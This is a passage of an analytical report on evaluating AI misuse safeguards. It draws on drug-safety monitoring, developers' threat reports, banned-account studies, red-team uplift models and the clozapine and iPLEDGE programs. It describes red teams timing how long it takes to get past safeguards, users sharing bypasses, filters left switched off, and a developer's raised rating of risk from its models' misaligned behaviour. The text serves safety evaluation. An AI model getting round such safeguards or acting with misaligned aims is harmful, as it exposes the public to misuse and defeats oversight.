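The FDA's database doesn't show how many people took each drug. A drug with 50 reports may be more dangerous than one with ten, or it may have ten times as many users. *Comprehensive Analysis of Gastrointestinal Injury Induced by Nonsteroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, which uses the database, notes that researchers therefore can't calculate how often an injury happens.

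Most injuries also go unreported. *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction* estimates that fewer than 10% of drug reactions reach the reporting system. Even severe reactions can go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. There were 674 cases over six years, and only 4% were reported to the national program.

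Under-reporting makes change harder to measure because the share of harms that people report varies, and publicity raises it. News coverage of side effects from statins, which lower cholesterol, led to significantly more reports from patients. Reports also tend to rise just after a drug goes on sale and then decline, a pattern known as the Weber effect. If reports of AI misuse follow the same pattern, a safeguard added a few months after launch would seem to reduce misuse even if it did nothing. A safeguard added during a scandal could seem to fail, because the publicity would bring in more reports.

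Researchers usually can't correct for this afterwards. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, a study of German reports from 2000 to 2019, lists media attention and changed legal requirements among the influences on the number of reports and concludes that nobody can work out how much each contributed.

Individual cases are hard to judge too. In a trial of the diabetes drug albiglutide, investigators who didn't know which patients were taking it attributed five deaths to the treatment. Three of the five patients had been on placebo, according to Ueda.

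Spontaneous reports are still useful because they can warn researchers of a problem that no trial was large enough to find. Researchers can then study it with better data. Some of these warnings are probably false. A 2011 analysis of reports linked the same class of diabetes drugs to thyroid cancer. Larger and better-designed studies of medical records have generally not found a link, although the trial results conflict.

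### Developers' threat reports

AI developers also publish case reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, ranging from Russian espionage to a network of fake dating apps. The company says these "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel cases. These cases are good evidence that serious misuse happens, but they can't show how common it is or whether it is increasing.

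Anthropic also tries to measure uplift, which it describes as how much more harm an attacker caused with AI than they would have without it. For cyberattacks, its investigators look at speed, scale and depth. One group went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A lone hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and got into at least 14. The company thinks campaigns like these would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

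That is plausible, and the investigators know a lot about how attackers used to work. But nobody observed what the same attackers would have done without the model, and the albiglutide trial shows that experts can badly misjudge individual cases. The attackers were also using Claude, Anthropic's model, with its safeguards on, so even a perfect estimate would measure only the uplift that remained, not how much the safeguards had reduced it.

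Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, and says Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. This finding could mean that the safeguards work, but it could also arise if few people had access to these models or if misuse of them was harder to detect. Figures on use would help to separate these explanations. Suppose a model accounts for 10% of all use and the company finds 30 cases of misuse across its models. If attackers chose models as other users do, and the company could detect misuse equally well on each, the chance that none of the 30 cases involved that model would be only 4%.

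Anthropic can't see what happens to an influence operation's content after it is posted, so it has to rely on outside research to learn whether anyone saw it. It rates the reach of each operation on a six-category scale. One network published at least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites but drew little visible engagement, which put it in the second-lowest category. A Russian-run operation that broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic reached the fourth category. Rating reach comes closer to measuring harm than counting banned accounts does. However, most of the content Anthropic found attracted little or no genuine audience, so banning a typical operation may have prevented very little harm.

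### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) is a more systematic analysis, by three Anthropic researchers, of 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of that period to 56.1% in the second.

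The researchers take this as a sign that AI is helping attackers carry out more sophisticated operations, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Requests to the model moved away from building malware and towards work inside networks that the attacker had already entered, which gives their reading some support. But better detection of that work could produce the same shift.

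The share of riskier accounts can also rise without any increase in their number. It would rise this much if the number of low-risk accounts fell by about 60% and the number of riskier ones stayed the same.

The sample may also contain too many serious attackers. Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger set that Anthropic banned because these had enough detail to classify the techniques, and people who do more with the model probably leave more detail. Comparisons with later years will be even harder. Anthropic has since expanded its detection of the techniques that go with high scores, so next year's banned accounts could look more dangerous even if users behave as before.

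### Incident databases

Incident databases collect cases involving many companies, mostly from news stories and other public reports. They can include harm done with open-weight models and with models whose developers publish nothing. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) list these databases, along with platform monitoring and journalists' investigations, as ways to find out whether people actually use AI for a given malicious purpose. They also warn of selection effects, because people who misuse AI try to hide it.

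AI incident databases probably miss a larger share of cases than drug databases do. A patient usually knows which drug they took, while a fraud victim often can't tell whether the scammer used AI, let alone which model. A deepfake of a celebrity is also more likely to make the news than one of a schoolgirl. The yearly count therefore partly reflects what interests journalists, so it would be a mistake to judge a safeguard by it.

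### How random audits could explain a rise in bans

Bans can rise because misuse increases, detection improves or rules become stricter. To find out which, a developer could have reviewers examine a random sample of accounts each quarter, using the same definition of misuse every time. The sample has to include accounts that the developer later bans, and the reviewers should not know which ones. The reviewers should also recheck a sample of bans against the same definition.

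In a hypothetical example, a developer has a million accounts, and bans rise from 1,000 in one quarter to 2,000 in the next. An audit covers 10,000 accounts.

| Situation | Misusing accounts found in the audit | Bans that meet the fixed definition | Estimated share of misusing accounts banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 100 | 1,000 of 1,000 | 10% |
| Next quarter, more misuse | 200 | 2,000 of 2,000 | 10% |
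| Next quarter, better detection | 100 | 2,000 of 2,000 | 20% |
| Next quarter, stricter rules | 100 | 1,000 of 2,000 | 10% |

The last column comes from scaling the audit up to all accounts. If 100 of 10,000 sampled accounts are misusing the model, there are about 10,000 such accounts in total, and 2,000 valid bans cover 20% of them. The sample is large enough to tell the situations apart, since the 95% interval around 100 is about 80 to 120.

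In an audit, though, reviewers would read the conversations of many honest users. Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual queries affects privacy much more directly than monitoring how companies train models. Reviewers will also overlook misuse that looks like ordinary work.

Random samples are also poor at finding very rare misuse. If an audit of 10,000 randomly chosen accounts finds no misuse, the rule of three gives an upper bound of three in 10,000, or 300 accounts in a million. A developer can do better by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and weighting the results to correct for it, but this only helps if dangerous accounts tend to look suspicious.

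### National cyberattack figures

Outside indicators avoid some of these problems because they don't depend on what a developer notices or chooses to publish. Two of them rose sharply in the autumn of 2026.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said in November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The report gives no count. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding far more vulnerabilities, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attackers exploiting them. Both could be true if reports of attacks arrived late, or if existing attackers were switching to AI tools without carrying out many more attacks.

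The agency also said that the AI tools are noisy and easy to detect. If so, its figures may include a larger share of AI-assisted attacks than of other attacks. If attackers switched to stealthier tools, the figures could fall even if the number of attacks did not.

The Japanese figures are actual counts. They come from *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent data leaks caused by unauthorised access, published by Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission. The regulator received 166 reports in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The October figure is about 52 a day, five times September's rate.

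A fivefold jump is too large to be chance, but it is a jump in reports rather than attacks. The Personal Information Protection Commission notes that a company and its contractor may both report the same event. One attack on a shared service can also affect many companies. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a later attack, on 13 November, on a data service called KARTE, which led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. The article also cites a private survey that found 237 breach cases in all of November, so the survey can't have counted each affected company separately.

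The regulator's summary doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the same figures, says that many of the breaches are thought to involve AI tools, but gives no number.

These figures don't show which models the attackers used, so they can't establish that AI safeguards failed. The NCSC blamed the rise largely on hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Attacks with open models aren't direct evidence of whether a closed model's filters work, and could even come from people whom those filters turned away. Attacks through resellers of closed models do suggest that some access controls are failing. Because the figures don't separate the two, a rise in the total doesn't show whether safeguards on closed models were improving, getting worse or staying the same.

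A fall in reports would not show that safeguards worked, either. In late October the Japanese government promised emergency countermeasures, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). If reports drop in 2027, the cause could be those measures, or companies may have fixed the weaknesses that attackers were using.

Investigators would get more useful figures by examining a random sample of incidents in depth each month and recording whether the attackers used AI and, where possible, which model. Evaluators would still need a comparison to estimate how many attacks a safeguard had prevented.

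### Near-misses and intermediate outcomes

A near-miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as an attack stopped before any data was lost. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-misses because crashes are too rare to learn from quickly. If there were 100 near-misses for every serious AI-assisted attack, an evaluator who counted near-misses could detect a halving of the rate in six weeks instead of eleven years.

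Near-misses can be used to track harm only if the two rise and fall together, and a safeguard can change that. Suppose 100 people a year attempt a serious attack, of whom ten succeed and 90 fail. A filter that stops half of the successful attacks leaves five successes and 95 failures, so near-misses rise as harm falls. An identity check that scares off half of the attackers also leaves five successes, but near-misses fall to 45. Evaluators therefore need to count all serious attempts and record how each one ended.

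Another option is to measure a step on the way to harm. Drug researchers did this for medullary thyroid cancer, which makes up only 1% to 2% of thyroid cancers. The diabetes drugs that Ueda reviewed caused these tumours in rodents and triggered the release of calcitonin, a hormone. In clinical trials, the drugs did not raise calcitonin in people. This is somewhat reassuring, even though the trials had far too few cancers to compare, because researchers understand how the hormone relates to the tumour.

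Cyberattacks also have recognisable steps. Of the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, 560 had used Claude to develop malware, which may never reach a victim. Only 54 had used it to move from one computer to another inside a network, which is much closer to harm. If a developer found 54 such accounts every year and its detection didn't change, it would need about ten months of data both before and after a new safeguard to detect a halving in their number. It would still have to check whether the attackers had moved to another model.

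Substitute measures such as near-misses are least reliable for the gravest harms. Most near-misses involve ordinary criminals, and a safeguard that stops them may not stop a well-funded group trying to make a biological weapon. The early steps of such a project can also look like legitimate research, so a developer might not recognise a near-miss. Estimates for these harms have to come mostly from risk models that combine test results with assumptions about attackers.

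## From safeguard tests to an estimate of harm

When a harm is too rare to count, evaluators can still use tests to measure how much effort a safeguard adds to misusing a model. They then estimate how many harmful attempts that added effort stops and how much damage those attempts would have done. Most of the numbers in these estimates come from expert judgement.

### Principles for testing safeguards

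The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, who might attempt it and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the planned safeguards. Some stop a user from getting harmful output, some keep dangerous people off the system, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, and have outsiders collect or assess some of it.
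4. Plan regular reassessments, because people will find new ways past the safeguards.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and share the reasoning with outside reviewers.

The first step would have helped many of the European drug surveys, because companies often set no threshold for them in advance. But the five steps leave open how much evidence is enough and how to convert a test result into an amount of harm.

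### An example safety case

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) try to fill that gap in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low in a given use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse, one based on the model not being capable enough to help much and the other on safeguards controlling a capable model. Clymer and colleagues wrote the second kind for a hypothetical developer, so their numbers are only illustrative.

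The developer starts with a threat model covering novices who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. Novices here are people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer also has to argue that the AI model could not add serious risk in any other way, such as by helping experts. If that argument is wrong, the calculation may leave out the main danger.

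Next, the developer measures how much effort it takes to get useful answers despite the safeguards. Specialists write requests that represent the help a novice would need. A red team, a group of people hired to get past the safeguards, tries to get the model to answer these requests usefully, and the developer records how long each member takes. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). Account bans would interrupt the test, so red-team members continue after a ban, and the developer adds the time a real user would have lost, using an estimate from a separate test.

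An uplift model then turns the added time into risk:

Risk = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year and D is the average damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success after spending time t is p(t), and f(t) is the distribution of how much time people are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success across everyone who tries. The developer calculates the risk without the model, with the model but no safeguards, and with the model and its safeguards.

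Suppose a novice needs answers to 60 requests and can use two answers a day. With the unsafeguarded model, they would have, say, a 10% chance of success after 30 days. If getting past the safeguards adds 60 days in total, they reach 10% only after 90 days. The safeguards reduce risk because some people will spend 30 days on an attempt but not 90.

The developer calculates the remaining uplift by subtracting the risk without the model from the risk with the safeguarded model, and releases the model only if the result is below a threshold, such as a number of expected deaths a year. A model that could hardly help anyone cause harm would therefore pass even if its safeguards did nothing.

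After release, the red team keeps looking for weaknesses. If the estimated risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues checked this deadline by simulating a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, because novices need time to make progress. They acknowledge a month would be too slow for harms that take only days. The method is therefore much better suited to estimating harm from long, difficult projects than from scams or fake intimate images, which may need only a few requests.

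### A simple model

A simpler version replaces the time curves with a single chance of persisting:

expected harm = Σ N · k · s · D

For each type of actor, N is the number of attempts a year, k is the chance of persisting past the safeguard, s is the chance of success after that, and D is the damage from a success. The symbol Σ means adding the results for all types.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* points out that the same model adds different amounts of risk for a novice, an expert, an organisation and a state, which is why splitting actors by type matters. In more than 20,000 tests of whether 14 models would help with fraud, the AI Security Institute used three profiles: non-technical individuals, technically skilled individuals and organised groups. The table applies the formula to these three types, using invented numbers.

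| Type of actor | Attempts a year | Chance of persisting | Chance of success | Damage per success | Harm without safeguard | Harm with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-technical individuals | 1,000 | 10% | 5% | $10,000 | $0.5 million | $0.05 million |
| Skilled individuals | 200 | 40% | 20% | $100,000 | $4 million | $1.6 million |
| Organised groups | 20 | 90% | 50% | $2 million | $20 million | $18 million |
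| Total | 1,220 | – | – | – | $24.5 million | $19.65 million |

The safeguard stops 1,022 of the 1,220 attempts, or 84%, but it reduces harm by only 20%. Organised groups make few attempts, but they cause most of the damage and rarely give up.

The last column assumes that everyone who gives up on this model stops altogether. Suppose instead that half of them switch to another AI model, where they are half as likely to succeed. They then cause about $1.2 million of harm with the other model, and the net reduction falls from $4.85 million to about $3.6 million, or 15% of the original harm.

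### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Starting value | Range tried | Net reduction in harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts by non-technical individuals | 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | $3.5 million to $4.0 million |
| Non-technical individuals who persist | 10% | 5% to 20% | $3.7 million to $3.6 million |
| Organised groups that persist | 90% | 80% to 100% | $5.1 million to $2.1 million |
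| Damage per success by organised groups | $2 million | $0.2 million to $20 million | $2.3 million to $17.1 million |
| Share of those who give up that switches models | 50% | 0% to 100% | $4.9 million to $2.4 million |

Better data on novices would hardly change the estimate, even though novices make most of the attempts. The estimate depends most on how much damage organised groups cause, partly because the range for that input is so wide. If everyone who gives up on the safeguarded model switches to one that is just as useful to them, the net reduction in harm is zero, whatever the other inputs are.

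Changing inputs one at a time can understate the uncertainty. If every organised group persists and everyone else who gives up switches models, the net reduction is $1.4 million, lower than either change produces alone. To account for this, researchers usually draw all the inputs at random from plausible ranges, thousands of times, and look at the spread of results.

Some uncertainties cancel out when the reduction in harm is expressed as a percentage. If every type of actor makes twice as many attempts, both the total harm and the amount the safeguard prevents double, so the reduction is still 15%. An evaluator who only wants to choose between two safeguards may therefore not need to know how common attempts are, as long as the estimated mix of actors is about right.

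Clymer and colleagues recommend cautious inputs, meaning ones that overstate risk, but they also warn against "crying wolf". Overstating each of five multiplied inputs by a factor of two overstates the result by a factor of 32. Such inputs can also overstate a safeguard's benefit if a developer reuses them to claim one. Raising the damage per success by organised groups from $2 million to $20 million increases the estimate of remaining harm, which is cautious, but it also makes the safeguard look almost five times as valuable. A cautious estimate of the benefit needs low figures for attempts and damage.

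### The response to added effort

Red-team tests can show that a safeguard adds 60 days of work, but not how many people would do that work. If half of the remaining would-be misusers give up with every 30 days of added work, 25% are left after 60 days. If half give up every 15 days, about 6% are left, and if half give up every 60 days, 50% are left. The same test result is therefore compatible with an eightfold range in the number of people who continue.

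Evaluators can also misjudge what holds attackers back. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) note in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that the FBI saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, although models could write convincing phishing emails. Another organisation recorded a sudden drop that year, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain name service. Writing the emails was probably not the main obstacle, so a safeguard that only made them harder to write would have prevented little phishing at the time. AI-assisted attacks have become much more common since then, but the main obstacle is still difficult to identify.

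*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack using the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage. For one kind, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, nine security experts estimated how AI would change each factor, discussed their answers and then estimated again.

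The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert gave a figure three times lower than the baseline without AI, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. For the other eight kinds of attack, the study used language models in place of experts. Both groups estimated the increase in risk for the ransomware scenario, and the human experts' figure was up to ten times the language models' figure, or more. All four factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty, so better data on just one would not fix the estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

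Experts have also directly estimated the effect of safeguards on biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median estimate of 0.3% for the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also kept their models closed and protected them better, and DNA suppliers had to screen customers and orders.

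That fall of 0.85 percentage points means at least 850 fewer expected deaths a year, so the measures would be very valuable if the experts are right. But the estimate covers AI safeguards and DNA screening together, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from each.

Two studies give some evidence of how accurate such experts are. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial. The median forecast was that 27% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40%. In the epidemic study, most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model had done so by April 2025. Experts seem to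 have underestimated what models could do on tests and overestimated how much that would help novices in a laboratory. These errors may partly offset each other in a risk estimate, but it isn't safe to assume they do.

### How testers differ from misusers

Clymer and colleagues want a red team that is more skilled than the average novice, earns large bonuses for success and owns no shares in the developer. Such a team should get past the safeguards faster than a novice would, so its estimate of the added effort is more likely to be too low than too high. But a small team can miss a way past the safeguards that one of millions of users finds. Once that person shares it, the added effort for everyone else could fall from 60 days to almost nothing. The uplift model is poorly suited to this case because it assumes attempts are independent, unless the developer keeps updating the measured effort.

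Test results also depend on the red team's composition, instructions, number of rounds and available tools, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Finding no weakness therefore doesn't show that the risk is low. Combining different kinds of test doesn't necessarily solve this. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that automated tests, expert red-teaming and uplift trials assume different kinds of misuser. If an evaluator combines an estimate of added effort from tests with experts and an estimate of the chance of success from tests with novices, the result may not describe any real misuser.

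The uplift model has other doubtful assumptions. It treats the number of attempts as fixed, although a helpful AI model could lead more people to try and a well-known safeguard could deter some. It also assumes that AI affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. Clymer and colleagues say that some of their assumptions are false and call the result a "toy model".

### The case for an explicit model

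They reply that an uncertain model of harm is generally more helpful than none. Developers have to decide whether to release an AI model anyway, and without a calculation they still rely on beliefs about attempts, persistence and damage. Writing these beliefs down lets critics find the one they disagree with. Someone who thinks the safeguard in the example is worthless can point to the assumed share of people who switch to another AI model, and others can then look for evidence on it.

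Forecasters can also update their estimates in response to new data. Before Parry and colleagues' forecasters saw the trial results, the middle half of their estimates of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After they saw the results and one another's predictions, their estimates moved closer together and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This closer agreement does not necessarily mean that the estimates became more accurate.

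The reply is convincing when the estimate is used to choose between safeguards or decide what to study next. It is much weaker when the estimate is used to show that risk is below a threshold, because the absolute numbers then have to be right. A developer could also place more confidence in a precise-looking figure than the inputs justify.

### Linking effort to harm

Drug researchers also use intermediate measures to estimate harm, but they can check whether those measures predict it. Clozapine can sharply lower a patient's count of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection, so its safety program required regular blood tests. Doctors know why a very low count is dangerous, and medical records show both the counts and which patients later became seriously ill. This evidence supports using the count to predict harm, but it doesn't show how much harm the program prevented, since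 doctors can order the same tests without it.

Nobody has comparable data linking the hours a red team needs to bypass safeguards with the harm that follows. Even the link between laboratory skill and epidemics is based on judgement. Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought the yearly risk of an outbreak would be 0.7%, about twice their earlier estimate, if a future trial found that AI raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%.

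Developers could test part of the method on fraud, which is common enough to count. They could use red-team results to predict how many flagged users will give up after a filter starts blocking them, then compare the prediction with the result of a randomised holdout. If the predictions were accurate for several filters, the method would deserve more trust for fraud, but only a little more for biological weapons, because the few people who want to make them may be far more persistent than fraudsters.

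### Estimates published in 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers both its models' abilities and its safeguards, but it gives its conclusions in words rather than numbers. It rates the risk of someone using its models to make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Anthropic says it is hard to estimate from test results how much a model would help a real attacker over several months, because it doesn't know enough about the attackers, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and testers have to use safer stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

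One of those tests had a numerical threshold, but for uplift rather than harm. People given two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with an unsafeguarded version of Claude Opus 4 and 25% with only the internet, a ratio of 2.53. This was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8 for stronger safeguards, but Anthropic applied them anyway as a precaution.

Verbal ratings are also hard to compare over time. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for a different risk, misaligned behaviour by its models in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low". A reader can't tell from those words alone whether the company thinks the risk doubled or rose a hundredfold.

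*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that companies set their thresholds ad hoc, and proposes expressing misuse thresholds as expected harm. Its formula multiplies the harm from a model by a number for how people can access it. Open public access through the developer's service counts as 1, vetted access counts as less, and downloadable models can count as more. This multiplier would capture much of what an access control achieves, but it is the part of the formula with the weakest evidence, and Anterola, Ball and colleagues chose its values themselves for illustration.

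Even the total harm used in the multiplication is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. For biological weapons, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support any number.

All these estimates also assume that the safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are probably much less likely than anonymous users to attempt an attack, so the added risk may have been small, but estimates of harm should still include such gaps. If a filter stops 90% of harmful attempts where it runs, and 10% of attempts happen where it doesn't, it stops 81% overall,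 and less if attackers seek out the gap.

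## Harm caused by safeguards

An evaluation that counts only prevented harm will always rate the strictest safeguard highest, even if it is a filter that blocks every request or a program that keeps a drug from every patient. The harm from a safeguard falls on people who go without an answer or a treatment, and whoever runs the safeguard rarely records it. The best-documented example of such harm involves the drug clozapine.

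### What clozapine does for patients, and to them

Schizophrenia causes delusions and hallucinations, and the usual drugs fail to control them in roughly a fifth to a third of patients. Clozapine is the only drug approved in the United States for these patients. FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024), a briefing for the agency's advisers, reports that in the trial behind the approval, 30% of people on clozapine had responded after six weeks, compared with 4% on another antipsychotic. In a later two-year trial of 956 people at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine attempted suicide or were hospitalized because of an imminent risk, compared with 32% on the antipsychotic olanzapine.

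Clozapine can cause severe neutropenia, an extreme shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection. The 1989 label put the risk at about 1.3% in the first year of treatment. Of 112 cases reported worldwide by the end of 1986, 35% were fatal. By 1997, when US patients were having regular blood tests, about 3% of 585 cases were fatal.

The FDA takes this as clear evidence that testing saves lives. Testing probably does, but the comparison may exaggerate how many, because routine tests also find cases that would have gone unnoticed in 1986 and treatment of neutropenia has improved. Taken at face value, the fall from 35% to 3% means about four fewer deaths for every 1,000 people who start the drug.

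### The tests and the program around them

Under clozapine's label, doctors were supposed to test patients weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. The REMS added paperwork to enforce this schedule. Doctors and pharmacies had to get certified, patients had to enrol, and doctors had to file test results before a pharmacy could dispense more of the drug. The program's benefit therefore comes only from tests that doctors would otherwise have skipped, and its harms include doses that patients missed because of the paperwork.

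The shared clozapine registry never worked as intended. Manufacturers created it in 2015 by merging six registries, and technical failures interrupted some patients' treatment. The following year the manufacturers estimated that 52% of patients would not get their clozapine if the system required a current blood test result on record, even though many of these patients may have had the test. In November 2021 a new contractor took over, everyone had to enrol again, and treatment was disrupted a second time. The FDA responded by not enforcing the main requirements.

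This gave researchers a partial view of prescribing without the program. In two studies of insurance claims, new patients had medians of 2.1 and 3.1 tests a month in the first six months, when they should have had about four. About 37% had no recorded test in the month before they started. Forms filed with the program showed more than 90% compliance, but they covered only patients whose doctors filed them.

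Deaths were rare despite the missing tests. Among 6,488 patients in the US veterans' health system, some followed for over 20 years, neutropenia caused by clozapine probably killed two. Veterans may have had closer monitoring than other patients, though, and many doctors elsewhere kept using the program voluntarily. The FDA concluded that it did not know what effect the REMS had on testing.

The number of patients harmed by the paperwork is also unknown. The briefing said that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, the FDA (2024) withdrew that estimate and reported that 64,208 patients had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. Fewer than that would presumably have gone without the drug, because some of their doctors would have completed the paperwork if there had been no exceptions.

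### When treatment stops

A psychiatrist quoted in Psychiatric News' *APA Files FOIA Request With FDA Seeking Resolution to Clozapine REMS Problems* said that missing a few doses of clozapine can bring symptoms back, and that doctors then have to restart the drug gradually to avoid side effects.

The blood tests themselves cause some people to stop taking clozapine. *Proportion and Reasons for Clozapine Discontinuation*, a meta-analysis, found that 34% of patients stopped the drug over an average of about two years. In the few studies that gave detailed reasons, 3.5% to 20% of all patients stopped because they did not comply with compulsory testing. Ending the REMS would not have kept all of these people on the drug, because they would still have needed the tests.

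Luykx, Stam and colleagues (2020), in *In the aftermath of clozapine discontinuation*, followed 2,250 Finnish patients who had stopped clozapine after taking it for at least a year. There were 77 deaths per 1,000 person-years while patients were taking no antipsychotic, and 15 while they were taking one. Much of that gap may be due to people who are already very ill stopping their medicines. The evidence on hospital readmission is better, because the researchers compared each patient with themselves at different times. The risk of readmission was 34% lower while patients were taking an antipsychotic than while they were taking none, and 51% lower if they had gone back to clozapine.

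Suppose the REMS was responsible for a quarter of the benefit of testing, or one death prevented per 1,000 new patients. If lack of treatment caused the whole Finnish gap of 62 deaths per 1,000 person-years, the program would cancel that benefit by leaving 16 patients in 1,000 untreated for a year. If lack of treatment caused only a fifth of the gap, it would take about 80 patients in 1,000. Neither number is a good estimate of what happened, but they show that a program can do net harm even if it interrupts treatment for only a small minority of patients.

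### Why the FDA ended the program

In November 2024 the FDA's advisers voted 14–1 that safe use did not require filing test results with the REMS, and 14–1 that it did not require the training. One adviser, an epidemiologist quoted by Psychiatric News (2024), wanted support for monitoring without "a punitive and technocratic approach."

On 24 February 2025, the FDA stopped expecting anyone to take part in its clozapine safety program, according to its *Information on Clozapine* (2025), and it formally removed the program that June. The FDA found that the drug's risk was much the same as in 1989, and it still recommends the same tests. It ended the program because doctors now knew about the risk, the label could warn them, and the program was getting in the way of treatment. Only about 148,000 Americans received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, perhaps 12% to 18% of those who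 might benefit.

The FDA's decision was reasonable, though the evidence was poor. After so many years, it was still unclear whether the REMS had prevented any deaths, but its burden was clear.

Evidence on the effects of ending the program is also weak. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* (Preusch, Hill and colleagues, 2026) used US health records in an interrupted time series. The average rate of new prescriptions rose gradually from 9.86 to 14.99 per 10,000 person-months, with no jump when the policy changed. But the number of patients starting clozapine fell from 154 a month to 140, and the rate rose only because the recorded population shrank by roughly 40%. If the patients who remained in the data were those in closest contact with their doctors, the rate could have risen without any change in prescribing. The study also did not measure neutropenia, so it can't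 show whether ending the program led to more deaths.

### Isotretinoin and the burden of compliance

The REMS for the acne drug isotretinoin, called iPLEDGE, is meant to prevent pregnancies during treatment. On 13 December 2021 the program moved to a new website, and many doctors, pharmacists and patients could not log in or get through to the call centre. Patients who could become pregnant had seven days after a pregnancy test to collect their pills. If they missed their first window, they had to wait 19 days before trying again, so a week-long fault could delay treatment by nearly a month. In 2023 the FDA told manufacturers to drop the 19-day wait.

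The same changeover fixed an older problem with iPLEDGE's patient categories. The program had sorted patients into males, females who could become pregnant, and other females, which left no suitable category for a transgender man with a uterus. According to *The Importance of Gender-Neutral Terminology in Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Programs*, some patients went without treatment because the categories conflicted with their gender identity. The new version sorts patients only by whether they can become pregnant.

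Evaluators had paid little attention to such harms. iPLEDGE had been running for 13 years when Charrow, Xia and colleagues (2019) set out to study them in *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex*. They noted that little was known about whether the program delayed or interrupted treatment.

*Physician Experiences With and Perspectives on Clozapine Prescribing* (Sarpatwari, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey to which 196 of 750 doctors replied. Of those who replied, 60% said that clozapine's testing requirement often delayed treatment and 71% said that it was a burden for patients, but 68% thought its advantages outweighed its disadvantages.

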